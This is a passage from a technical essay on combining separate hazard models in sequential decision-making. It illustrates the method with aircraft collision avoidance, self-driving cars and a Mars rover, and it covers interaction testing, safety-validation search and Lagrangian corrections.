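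They then compared rules that combine the costs themselves. Since lower costs are better, the rule that chooses the action with the largest minimum value becomes one that chooses the action with the smallest maximum cost. In one simulated encounter, the first intruder was a threat and the second was flying away. The costs, in thousandths, were as follows.

| Action | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum | Maximum |
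|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 5.95 | 1.00 | 6.95 | 5.95 |
| Climb | 7.41 | 1.00 | 8.41 | 7.41 |
| No alert | 6.01 | 0.00 | 6.01 | 6.01 |

The maximum rule selects a descent, which took the aircraft safely between the two intruders in the simulation. TCAS issued a climb alert, but too late to prevent a near-collision. The sum rule selects no alert at that moment. The departing aircraft poses no danger, but its model still includes the cost of an alert, so the sum counts that cost twice.

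The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it counts only one collision risk. Suppose two intruders each have an expected collision cost of 0.9 without an alert and 0 with one, and an alert costs 1. The sum is 1.8 without an alert and 2 with one, and the maximum is 0.9 without an alert and 1 with one, so neither rule produces an alert. Yet one alert, at a cost of 1, would prevent expected collision costs of 1.8.

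Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, proved that this always happens. If not alerting is the best action against each intruder alone, it has the lowest cost in every model, and therefore the lowest sum and the lowest maximum. Neither rule can therefore produce an earlier alert than the one-intruder logic, even when the pilot needs extra time to pass above or below both aircraft.

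A rule that Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed avoids both errors by storing the two kinds of cost separately:

$$\sum_n J^{(n)}_{\text{collision}}(a) + \max_n J^{(n)}_{\text{action}}(a).$$

Here $J^{(n)}_{\text{collision}}(a)$ is the expected collision cost of action $a$ for intruder $n$, and $J^{(n)}_{\text{action}}(a)$ is the expected cost of alerts and changes of advice. In the example with 0.9 and 1, this rule compares 1.8 with 1 and produces an alert. A rover could likewise add the damage from each hazard but count a lost day or a wasted drive only once. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mapped where this rule would alert, but their large simulations covered only the sum and the maximum.

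They ran those simulations on 500,000 encounters in which one equipped aircraft met two intruders that had no avoidance system. They generated the encounters from a statistical model of radar data.

| Method | Near-collisions per 100,000, perfect sensors | Near-collisions per 100,000, realistic sensors | Encounters with an alert, realistic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum cost | 85 | 142 | 73% |
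| Smallest summed cost | 106 | 168 | 65% |
| TCAS | 294 | 296 | 76% |

Both rules did clearly better than TCAS. The maximum was safer than the sum but produced more alerts, so its advantage partly reflects a different balance between safety and disruption. The reward settings mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. When the MDP included a small reward for not alerting, near-collisions under the maximum rule rose from 85 to 114 with perfect sensors, a larger change than the gap between the two rules. The comparison doesn't show how far either rule falls short of the best joint policy, because it didn't include a solved three-aircraft model.

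### From the first tests to ACAS X

Asmar developed the approach further for ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. A search of nine months of radar records had found 3,803 encounters with several threats, 95 per cent of which involved three aircraft. Asmar's main change was to count an intruder's costs only if the system would alert if that intruder were the only one. In the encounter with the departing aircraft, this removes the second column, and the sum then also favours descending.

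With this filter, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Asmar simulated about 2.3 million encounters between an equipped aircraft and two unequipped ones. The maximum rule cut near-collisions to 9.3 per cent of the rate with no avoidance system, the sum cut them to 9.4 per cent, and TCAS cut them to 12 per cent. Both rules produced alerts in 43 per cent of encounters, against 66 per cent for TCAS. The sum led to somewhat fewer reversals of advice.

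The hardest case is still an aircraft between two intruders, where the filter doesn't remove the error. Waiting looks low-risk against each intruder alone, as it did for the rover on the slope, because the aircraft can later climb away from one or descend away from the other, but it can't do both at once.

ACAS X therefore has an extra advisory for such cases, telling the pilot to level off and pass between the intruders. Asmar left it out of the one-intruder models because they might otherwise issue it in ordinary encounters. Combining those models' values therefore can't select it, so separate rules decide when to use it. The system tells the pilot to level off when the best actions against two intruders are in opposite directions, or when two other equipped aircraft send conflicting instructions. It doesn't do so when an unequipped intruder is within 150 feet vertically, unless that intruder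 and the pilot's aircraft are separating fast enough.

Even with these additions, ACAS X caused about 19 per cent more near-collisions than TCAS that would not have happened without any system, in encounters between two equipped aircraft and one unequipped one, although it had fewer near-collisions overall. Many of those it caused occurred when advice for avoiding the other equipped aircraft sent the pilot towards the unequipped one. Asmar recommends more work on these cases, noting that the aviation community considers them worse than near-collisions a system fails to prevent.

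The method scales well. The time to choose an action grew in proportion to the number of intruders. In artificial stress tests with up to ten aircraft converging on one point, ACAS X did much better than TCAS when there were more than three aircraft.

RTCA, an American organisation that develops requirements for aircraft electronics, has since published standards for ACAS X, one for large aircraft in 2018 and one for unmanned aircraft in 2020. The memory limit that ruled out a joint model in 2011 is less of an obstacle today, at least on the ground. A ground computer could solve a three-aircraft model to measure how much worse the combined answers are, even if the full table were never installed on an aircraft.

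### Arbitration in self-driving cars

A self-driving car can't know in advance how many vehicles and pedestrians it will meet. So Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017), in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, prepared a set of decision problems in advance and had the car start a copy of the relevant one for each road user it encounters. Each copy recommends an action, and an arbitration rule puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that any copy recommends. If the order is stop, edge forward, go, the car follows the most cautious recommendation. Wray and colleagues tested the system in six simulated scenarios and on a prototype vehicle.

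This rule suits a junction because stopping usually protects the car from every road user. Aircraft maneuvers have no natural order of caution, since climbing to avoid one intruder may lead into another. Nor do a rover's moves north, south, east and west. For a car among many road users, Bouton's *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* combines values instead of recommendations, which is closer to the aircraft method.

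Other systems combine priority with a veto. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, sort a car's possible behaviours, such as changing lane or parking, by priority or cost. A separate program checks each behaviour's planned movement for problems such as collisions and breaches of traffic rules, and the car carries out the first behaviour that passes. If none of the usual behaviours passes, the car can continue its last command or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop, which needs no check. In simulations this significantly reduced accident risk. Experimental behaviours can be included safely, but only to the extent that the checking program identifies danger correctly.

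In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues run only one decision process at a time, so they don't have to combine values. A main process plans the car's route as if there were no obstacles. The system keeps an estimate of whether an obstacle is present and what kind it is. When an obstacle seems likely enough, it suspends the main process and starts a handler for a static, stop-and-go or unpredictable obstacle. If it has no suitable handler, it gives control to the human driver.

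Each handler has 40 states, which combine five positions relative to the obstacle with two possibilities each for the left lane, the right lane and whether the obstacle is blocking the way. With 30 road intersections and three kinds of obstacle, a joint model would have $30 \times 40^3$, or 1.92 million, states. The separate models have 150 in total, not counting the small model that switches between them.

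Svegliato and colleagues tested the design on a route with 12 obstacles, three of each kind and three that no automatic handler could recognise. Without handlers, every obstacle led to a collision or an endless wait. When the human driver dealt with every obstacle, the car drove itself for 51 per cent of the time and the route took 750 seconds. With all three automatic handlers, the driver took over only for the three unrecognised obstacles, the car drove itself for 84 per cent of the time and the route took 600 seconds. Neither of these two setups had any incidents.

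This design would suit a rover's rare emergencies better than its everyday hazards. Svegliato and colleagues' proof that a handler eventually succeeds assumes the car can always stop safely and wait, but a solar-powered rover that stops in shadow may run out of power. The system also assumes at most one exception at a time, while a rover's battery temperature, wheel damage, dust and radio quality matter at every step. If a rover suspended its main plan to warm a cold battery, a handler with no wheel variable might drive it across sharp gravel because that was the shortest route into the sun. Svegliato and colleagues leave simultaneous, interacting exceptions to future work.

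## Interactions that a sum cannot represent

A loss that depends on two hazards at once is missing from every single-hazard model, and no rule for combining the models' values can recover it. The total can therefore be wrong even when each model describes its own hazard correctly. Some interactions make the sum too optimistic and others too pessimistic. When hazards share a cause, the sum still gives the correct expected total but does not show how often the losses occur together.

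### Harm that arises only jointly

Suppose a rover has a main transmitter and a backup. Losing either one alone carries no penalty, but losing both carries a penalty of 100. A model of the main transmitter in which the backup always works gives a value of 0 whether or not the main one works. The model of the backup does the same, so the sum of the two is 0 in all four states, including the one where both transmitters have failed.

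A modeller who knows the true values can fit the two terms to them, but this helps only to a limited extent. The table shows the additive fits with the smallest average squared error, first with the four states weighted equally, and then with each transmitter independently out of action 10 per cent of the time.

| Transmitters out of action | True value | Sum of separate models | Best fit, equal weights | Best fit, 10% failures |
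|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Main only | 0 | 0 | −25 | −9 |
| Backup only | 0 | 0 | −25 | −9 |
| Both | −100 | 0 | −75 | −19 |

The equal-weight fit is wrong by 25 in every state, and it values a healthy rover at 25 although no state is worth more than 0. The other fit is closer in the common states, but it is wrong by 81 when both transmitters are out, because that state has little weight, occurring only 1 per cent of the time.

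These errors affect decisions. Suppose the rover can repair one transmitter, which subtracts 30 from its reward. If we ignore later failures, the repair is worth 100 when both transmitters are out and nothing when only one is. An additive value function assigns the repair the same value whatever the state of the other transmitter, 50 in the first fit and 10 in the second. The planner therefore repairs every fault under the first fit and none under the second, when it should repair a transmitter only if both are out.

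Two hazards can also cause joint harm without a backup part being involved, if they reduce the same safety margin. If dust blocks 30 per cent of a rover's power and a poor tilt loses 30 per cent of what remains, either one alone leaves 70 per cent and the two together leave 49 per cent. A heater that needs half the normal power keeps running under either hazard alone but fails under both.

### The loss of the Spirit rover

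Something similar happened to Spirit, a solar-powered NASA rover that landed on Mars in January 2004. Spirit was in the southern hemisphere, where the winter sun stays low in the northern sky, so its operators parked it each winter with its panels tilted north. As its third winter approached, its panels were dustier than they had been in its second, according to NASA's *Heading for Next Winter Haven*. Parking on a north-facing slope still let the panels generate enough electricity for Spirit to survive, according to NASA's *Spirit Near "Stapledon" on Sol 1802*.

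Spirit's right-front wheel also failed in 2006, and the rover drove nearly another kilometre afterwards, according to *NASA's Spirit Rover Completes Mission on Mars* from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission. In 2009 it broke through a crust into loose sand. Its power was improving then because wind had cleaned the panels three times in a month, but JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* notes that the dead wheel made the situation harder. A second wheel failed later that year.

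Winter then came while the rover was still stuck. JPL's *Spirit's Rear View After Parking for Fourth Winter* reports that it was tilted 9 degrees south, whereas it had tilted north in the three earlier winters. In JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Has Uncertain Future as Sixth Anniversary Nears*, a JPL power engineer estimated that, at the rate dust was building up, even level panels would barely have powered the survival heaters. Spirit last made contact on 22 March 2010. According to JPL's *Alternatives Have Begun in Bid to Hear from Spirit*, most of its heaters were off that winter, its interior got colder than in any earlier winter, and the cold could have damaged its electronics.

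The usual remedy for low power was to drive to a better slope, but the sand and the failed wheels had made that impossible. In a power model with no wheel variable, this remedy would still have been available, and in a wheel model with no power variable, the sand trap would have counted only as a loss of driving. The case isn't a clean experiment, since dust and weather varied from winter to winter and nobody could inspect the rover to confirm what failed.

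### One hazard that changes another's dynamics

Suppose that heat makes wheel damage more likely, which the rover example has so far left out. The wheels suffer damage with probability 0.01 per step when the rover is cool and 0.05 when it is hot, and the rover is hot 20 per cent of the time. A wheel model without a temperature variable uses the average probability, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018.

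| Ten steps of driving | Chance of wheel damage |
|---|---|
| Averaged model | 1 − 0.982¹⁰ = 17% |
| Rover stays cool | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 10% |
| Rover stays hot | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% |

As with the battery model that averaged over wheel conditions, the error can change the decision. If damage carries a penalty of 100 and waiting for the rover to cool carries a penalty of 20, a hot rover should wait, because the expected penalty is 30 for waiting and 40 for driving at once. Under the averaged model, the expected penalty is 37 for waiting and 17 for driving at once, so the rover would drive.

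An engineer who checks the model against past drives could easily miss this error. If every ten-step drive is either all hot or all cool, and 20 per cent are hot, the overall rate of damage is 16 per cent, close to the predicted 17. The engineer would see the error only after sorting the drives by temperature.

Models of self-driving cars can include influences of this kind explicitly. In some experiments, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that the driving policy fails at a rate of 0.001 after a perception failure, and at $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ when the car detects the hazard correctly and in time. The paper points out that perception failures are rare, which limits their effect on overall safety. But at a normal rate of $10^{-6}$, a perception failure in one case out of a thousand is enough to double the overall failure rate.

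### Common causes

Two failures can also occur together without either affecting the other. A dust storm might dim a rover's panels and damage an exposed instrument. Suppose each failure has a probability of 10 per cent and costs 50. The expected total cost is 10 whether the failures are independent or always come from the same storm, because expected costs add even when the events are correlated. The correlation changes only how the losses are distributed.

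| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 81% | 90% |
| One failure | 18% | 0% |
| Both failures | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |

A planner that minimises only expected cost can ignore this difference if the costs add. The difference matters if losing both parts costs an extra 100, because the expected extra cost is then 1 for independent failures and 10 for a shared cause. It also matters to a planner that must keep the chance of a total loss below some limit. The two hazard models are not enough in either case, because each gives only its own 10 per cent, and the chance of losing both parts could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

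A shared cause can make failures coincide much more often even if it doesn't account for all of them. If two failures each occur 10 per cent of the time, storms cause both 5 per cent of the time, and the remaining failures are independent, the two coincide 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if all failures were independent. The gap widens quickly with more hazards. Four failures that each occur 10 per cent of the time all coincide once in 10,000 cases if they are independent, but once in ten if a single cause accounts for all of them.

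Engineers face the same problem when they split an overall safety target into targets for separate parts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, warns that ignoring dependencies or interactions in this step may make the validation invalid.

### Losses that can happen only once

A frozen battery and a dead radio link can each make the rover lose the same day's work, and adding their losses counts that day twice. The extreme case is losing the whole rover. Suppose the rover is worth 100 and each of four hazards independently has a 30 per cent chance of destroying it. The hazard models' expected losses add up to 120, which is more than the rover is worth. The true expected loss is 100 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 76.

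When the risks are small, double counting causes little error over a single step. If each hazard has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the rover in that step, the summed expected loss is 4 and the true expected loss is 3.94. But over 100 steps, each model gives an expected loss of 63, for a sum of 254, while the true figure is 98. The error grows because in each model the rover continues, and risks destruction again, after another hazard would already have destroyed it.

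Double counting overstates the danger to the rover, which can lead to poor choices about which hazard to reduce. Suppose dust has a 90 per cent chance of ending the mission and wheel damage has an independent 30 per cent chance. Removing the wheel risk lowers the total chance of loss from 93 to 90 per cent, a reduction of 3 percentage points. Under the sum, the reduction would be 30 points, so a planner that relied on it would put far too much effort into protecting the wheels of a rover that dust will probably destroy.

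### The interaction contrast

A simple test can detect most of these problems for a given pair of hazards. The tester runs the combined policy, meaning the one that results from combining the hazard models, in four settings: with neither hazard, with each hazard alone, and with both. If $c_{10}$ is the average cost with only the first hazard present, and the other subscripts work in the same way, the interaction contrast is

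$$I = c_{11} - c_{10} - c_{01} + c_{00}.$$

When the costs are a sum of one term per hazard, every term appears in $I$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $I$ is zero. If $I$ is positive, the two hazards together add more to the cost than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, they add less. The best equal-weight additive fit is wrong by a quarter of $I$ in each of the four settings, which gives the error of 25 for the transmitters.

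| Example | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main and backup transmitter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Heat (cost 5 by itself) and wheel wear | 0 | 5 | 9.6 | 45.1 | 30.5 |
| Two failures of 50 with a shared cause | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Two hazards that each destroy the rover | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The contrast for the shared cause is zero because the tester switches the hazards on and off by hand, which removes whatever normally makes them occur together. To find a shared cause, the tester has to check records of how often the hazards coincide. If each hazard is present on 100 days out of 1,000 and the two are independent, both should be present on about ten days, so 50 such days would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

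A simulator that draws each hazard's next level from that hazard's own model cannot represent heat wearing out the wheels, so the test would miss that effect even if it were large. The tester needs real hardware or a simulator that represents the physics of the whole rover. The tester should also use the same policy in all four settings, since a policy's responses can themselves create an interaction, as when dust and a weak radio link call for different destinations.

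Random variation makes small contrasts hard to measure. With $N$ runs per setting and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the loss per run, the standard error of the contrast is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For a loss of 100 that occurs in 10 per cent of runs, $\sigma$ is 30, so a standard error of 1 requires 3,600 runs per setting, or 14,400 in total. Using the same random weather and terrain in all four settings usually reduces the number of runs needed. Computing the contrast separately for different parts of the map is also useful, because a positive interaction in one place can cancel a negative one elsewhere.

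When outcomes are probabilities, the contrast can be nonzero even if the hazards act independently. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests image and text classifiers under combinations of changes such as blur and altered image contrast. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time under one change and 80 per cent under another, and the changes act independently, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time under both. The failure rates are then 10, 20 and 28 per cent. If there are no failures on unchanged images, the contrast is 28 − 10 − 20 = −2 percentage points, because a classifier can get an image wrong only once. Taking the contrast of the logarithms of the success rates removes this overlap, and any contrast that remains points to a real dependence.

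### How many combinations to test

For $n$ hazards that are either present or absent, testing every pair takes one run with no hazards, $n$ runs with one hazard and $n(n-1)/2$ runs with two, where each run is a batch large enough to give a reliable average. Testing every triple adds $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ more runs.

| Hazards | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
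| 10 | 56 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |

The savings are also large when hazards have several levels. The rover's four hazards have 10 × 8 × 6 × 12 = 5,760 combinations of levels in each cell. Testing every pair of levels, with the other two hazards at their harmless levels, requires 407 of these combinations. Adding triples raises the number to 2,295.

Whether it is safe to stop at pairs depends on how often harm requires three or more hazards. If three faults cause a loss of 100 together and none otherwise, every pairwise test gives a contrast of zero. Some evidence from software suggests that such cases are a minority. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes the agency's studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer.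 NIST stresses that testing pairs alone is not enough. Software testing researchers still rely on this pattern, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) repeats.

A software fault often depends on a few conditions in one line of code, such as a zero altitude together with a low volume. This may not be true of physical hazards, because the whole machine shares heat, power and time. If a rover can safely lose half its power and five hazards each take 12 per cent of it, the rover can withstand any four of them, which take 48 per cent, but not all five, which take 60 per cent.

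Arif and colleagues tried to predict success rates under three simultaneous changes from tests with at most two. With three kinds of change and six levels of severity each, including zero, there are 216 tests: one with no change, 15 with a single change, 75 with two and 125 with three. They ran the 91 tests with at most two changes and used the results to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Across five tasks, over 90 per cent of its predicted success rates were within 10 percentage points of the truth. Where all three changes were fairly severe, the error in the average success rate was at most 11 points. This is accurate enough for comparing classifiers, but an error of several points is too large when the chance of a hazard destroying a rover must be below one in a thousand per drive.

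Another way to save tests is to include many pairs or triples in each one. With ten yes-or-no hazards, thirteen well-chosen tests can cover all 960 possible settings of three hazards. Such sets of tests are called covering arrays. They are good at revealing that some combination fails, but each test includes several hazards, so finding the ones responsible takes more runs.

Testing each hazard thoroughly on its own is a poor substitute for testing hazards together. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four AI models on questions about images, making 40 single changes to each question, half to the image and half to the wording, and 400 combinations of an image change and a wording change. In one case, a slight blur and a few misread letters each left the answer correct, but the two together changed it from black to brown. For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that passed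 every single-change test failed at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. Some of these questions may have failed only because there were ten times as many combinations as single changes, which gave a fragile answer more chances to fail.

Testing only the strongest changes wasn't enough either. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11 to 14 per cent failed at a weaker setting. Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so a stronger setting might alter different letters instead of including the weaker change. A rover can also pass the strongest test and fail a weaker one, but for a different reason. If its policy is to stop driving at the worst dust level, a test at that level will never reveal a problem with driving in dust, and the dangerous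 level is the one just below, where it still drives.

Wan and Wang ran at most 25 combined tests per question. For the Qwen models, they found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions by starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models. They found 65 to 68 per cent by starting with the strongest changes, and 53 to 57 per cent by using covering arrays. A rover team could likewise start with the combinations that caused trouble for earlier rovers or earlier versions of the policy.

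### Searching for rare coincidences

Ordinary simulation rarely produces the combinations of events that matter. If two independent faults each occur in one run out of a thousand, they coincide in one run out of a million, so a tester needs about ten million runs to see ten coincidences. A tester who already suspects a particular pair can start the runs with both faults present. But a failure may depend on a sequence of events that nobody has thought of, such as a gust just after a wheel slips. Finding such a sequence takes a search that steers the simulation towards dangerous states.

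*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to do this for systems such as cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. "Black-box" means the search uses only the system's behaviour, not its internal design. Many of the methods measure how close a run came to failing, for example by the smallest distance between two vehicles. One of them, multilevel splitting, runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to failure, makes random variations of them and repeats. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the proportions kept at each stage. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10 per cent takes about 100 million ordinary runs. With six stages that each keep a tenth of the runs, it takes about 32,000 in the ideal case.

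The measure of danger can guide the search only if it reflects the interaction. If it counts only damage so far, a rover with one broken transmitter scores the same as a rover with none. A better measure would be the number of working transmitters or, in Spirit's case, the power left after heating. Choosing a good measure requires some idea of how the hazards might combine.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, avoid the need for such a measure by computing the probability of failure $v(s)$ from each state $s$. They start from the failure states and work backwards with a form of the Bellman equation. The random events that affect the car are called disturbances. If disturbance $x$ has natural probability $p(x \mid s)$ and leads to state $s'$, the search chooses it with probability

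$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose a gust has probability 0.01 and leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.5, while the failure probability without a gust is 0.001. The overall failure probability $v(s)$ is then about 0.006, and the search chooses the gust about 83 per cent of the time. Corso and colleagues prove that with exact values of $v$, the search produces each failure in proportion to its natural probability.

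### Splitting the search itself

This method needs a value for every state, so it faces the same growth in states as the planner. Corso and colleagues tested it on a car turning left across traffic, where each vehicle has 900 possible states. The car and one other vehicle have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but with four other vehicles there are about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. So they solved four small problems, each with the car and one other vehicle, and trained a neural network on simulations of the whole scene to combine the four failure probabilities. The network averages them with weights that depend on the state, and also includes an estimate that it learns from scratch.

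| Search method | Runs ending in a collision, two vehicles | Runs ending in a collision, five vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probabilities | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Computed failure probabilities | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts the disturbance probabilities towards those seen in failures. With five vehicles, the decomposed search found collisions about 200 times as often as simulation with natural probabilities. These collisions were also far more likely to occur in reality than those found by making all disturbances equally likely. That approach mostly produced strings of very rare events.

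These results show that a decomposed search can find many failures, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles interactions. Four vehicles with seven possible disturbances each have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step. To keep the problem manageable, Corso and colleagues let only one vehicle have a disturbance at each step, which leaves 28 options. The search can still find failures in which one vehicle brakes and another speeds up a moment later, but it can't find failures that require both at the same instant. They acknowledge that this limits the complexity of the failures it can find. In their example, one vehicle signals a turn but drives straight on, which leads the car to pull out, so a model of that vehicle alone might well have been enough to find the failure.

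Simple rules for combining the answers to the small problems can miss joint interactions, as Corso and colleagues warn in their survey. Suppose two vehicles are each easy to avoid, but together they block every way out. The failure probability in each small problem is close to zero, so the mean, maximum and minimum are too. A weighted average has the same weakness, so the estimate learned from scratch has to account for the missing danger. This danger can be learned only from simulations of the whole scene that reach the blocked position, which a search guided by the small problems is unlikely to reach.

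The survey also describes a method by Dreossi and co-authors that looks for interactions more directly. Their system includes a neural network that recognises objects. They first search for failures with a perfect recogniser, then with one that performs as badly as possible. Situations that are safe even with the worst recogniser need no further work, and failures that occur even with a perfect one aren't caused by recognition errors. The computationally intensive search for actual recognition errors covers only the situations that are safe with the perfect recogniser and unsafe with the worst one.

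A rover team could use the same idea for wheels and dust. With 3,200 combinations of cell and wheel damage and six dust levels, there are 19,200 cases. If only 200 of the 3,200 combinations are safe with clean panels and unsafe with the heaviest dust, the team has to examine only those 200 in detail, or 1,200 cases. But this works only if the heaviest dust is the most dangerous level, which may not be true for a rover that stops driving in heavy dust.

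## Correcting a sum that misses interactions

Once a rover team knows which hazards interact, it can correct for most of the effects the sum misses without solving the joint model. The methods range from merging two hazard models, which takes seconds of computing, to training a neural network on hundreds of thousands of simulated steps with every hazard present. They correct different errors, so using more computing doesn't always help.

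### Merging the hazards that interact

If heat speeds up wheel wear and nothing else interacts, one merged model of battery temperature and wheel damage is enough. It has a separate probability of wheel damage for each temperature, so its policy can have the rover wait when it is hot and drive when it is cool.

Merging hazards also removes the illusion of control between them. On the slope, a merged model of radio and wheels allows only one exit, so waiting has a value of −10 and the rover retreats.

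Correcting for a joint penalty takes even less work. For the main and backup transmitters, the team can keep every existing model unchanged and add a small one that tracks both transmitters and contains only the penalty of 100 for losing both. As before, each piece of the reward belongs in one model, along with every variable that influences it.

Following the rule takes larger models when interactions overlap. If wheel wear depends on both heat and dust, computing the wheel penalty requires a model of all three hazards, with 192,000 states. An approximation that takes less computation is to build a model for each pair of hazards and combine them. Models for all six pairs of rover hazards have 190,400 states in total, about a twelfth as many as the joint model, and take about six seconds to solve. Models for the four triples would add 1,094,400 states, nearly half as many as the joint model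 has. A team that needs triples for this rover should instead solve the joint model, which takes 11 minutes.

With more hazards, the pair and triple models are much faster to solve than the joint model. For a rover with seven hazards, the joint model would take about 200 days to solve. The 21 pair models together have 742,400 states and take 23 seconds, and the 35 triple models together have 11.5 million states and take about 18 minutes.

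Pair models overlap, so the planner can't simply add them up. With four hazards, each one appears in three pairs, and a plain sum would count its penalties three times. For $n$ hazards, subtracting the surplus gives

$$V \approx \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} - (n-2) \sum_i V_i,$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the value from the model of hazards $i$ and $j$, $V_i$ is the value from the model of hazard $i$ alone, and every model evaluates the same policy. If no hazards interact, the formula reduces to the ordinary sum. If they interact only in pairs, it adds each interaction once.

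The formula can produce large errors when many hazards overlap. Suppose again that a rover is worth 100 and that each of four hazards may independently destroy it. The table shows the expected loss under each approximation.

| Chance for each hazard | Separate models | With pairs | With pairs and triples | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 34 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 30% | 120 | 66 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
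| 60% | 240 | 24 | 110 | 97 |
| 100% | 400 | −200 | 200 | 100 |

At 10 or 30 per cent, correcting for pairs removes most of the error. At 100 per cent, the corrected estimate shows a gain of 200 even though destruction is certain, because the six overlaps subtracted total 600 and the four losses total only 400. A planner can prevent this by keeping the estimate between the largest loss in any pair model and 100. Even so, pair corrections are most reliable when interactions are small and the correction is least needed.

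Bouton suggests a similar step for self-driving cars, in which each subproblem contains the car and two other road users instead of one. Such a subproblem can represent a moving truck that hides a pedestrian, which separate models of the truck and the pedestrian can't. With ten other road users, there are 45 subproblems. Bouton lists the lack of safety guarantees as an open problem for the approach.

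### A price for a shared resource

Some hazards interact only because responding to them requires the same resource. Suppose the rover has an arm that can brush dust off the panels, free a wheel or realign the antenna, but can do only one of these per step. A planner that solves each hazard model separately treats the arm as always free in each one. *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* studied problems like this, in which tasks evolve independently and only resource limits link them. Its heuristics used the solutions for single tasks to build approximate plans for thousands of tasks.

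Lagrangian decomposition replaces the limit with a price. Each model may use the repair slot whenever it likes, but pays $\lambda$ each time. The planner solves the models separately at that price and then adds back the price of one slot per step:

$$V^*(s) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} + \sum_i V_i^{\lambda}(s_i).$$

Here $V_i^{\lambda}(s_i)$ is the best value achievable in model $i$ when $\lambda$ is subtracted for each repair slot used. The right-hand side is an upper bound for any $\lambda \ge 0$. A plan that respects the limit uses at most one slot per step, so at most $\lambda$ is subtracted per step and $\lambda$ is added back. Optimizing each model separately, without the shared limit, can then only raise the total.

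Suppose that in a single step, cleaning the panels would save 10, freeing the wheel 7, and realigning the antenna 4. With one slot, the rover can save at most 10.

| Price | Panels | Wheel | Antenna | Price added back | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A price of zero gives the sum of the separate optima, which is too optimistic. Any price from 7 to 10 gives the correct total, and strictly between those two prices, only the panels are worth repairing. The bound is convex in the price, so the planner can find the best price with a simple search that solves only the small models at each trial.

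The price also gives a rule for choosing which part to repair. For each part, the planner finds the price at which repairing it and leaving it are equally good, then repairs the part with the highest such price. Zhang (2022) traces the rule's history in *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals*. Peter Whittle proposed it in 1988 and conjectured that it becomes optimal as the number of parts grows. Other mathematicians later proved this under certain conditions, but a rover with three repairable parts is far from that limit.

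### Prices on disagreement

The rover also has to make one driving decision for all its hazards, since it can't drive north for one and stay put for another. Zhang describes an airline problem with the same structure. A passenger's itinerary uses several flights, and the airline has to accept it on all of them or none. Each flight's model gets its own copy of the decision, and a constraint requires the copies to agree. Lagrangian decomposition then replaces that constraint with a penalty for disagreement.

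The same method works for the rover on the slope. After the rover waits, leaving by the left has a penalty of 10 in the wheel model and none in the radio model, and leaving by the right has the reverse. Suppose we move the penalty for going left from the wheel model to the radio model. Either exit then has a value of −10 in the radio model and 0 in the wheel model. The sum is −10, which is the true value of waiting, so the rover retreats. If we moved only 5 of the penalty, the sum would be −5, which is too high but lower than the −3 for retreating, so the rover would still retreat.

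One fixed correction works in this example because the conflict is always the same. On a real map, the right correction would depend on the place and the hazard levels, and a correction that varied with all of them would recreate the joint model.

### How far off the price can be

Pricing a resource treats it as divisible. Suppose the arm has three hours, and two repairs each take two hours and save 10. Only one repair fits, so the true saving is 10. The best price, 5 per hour, gives a bound of 15, which is what the arm would save if it could complete one and a half repairs.

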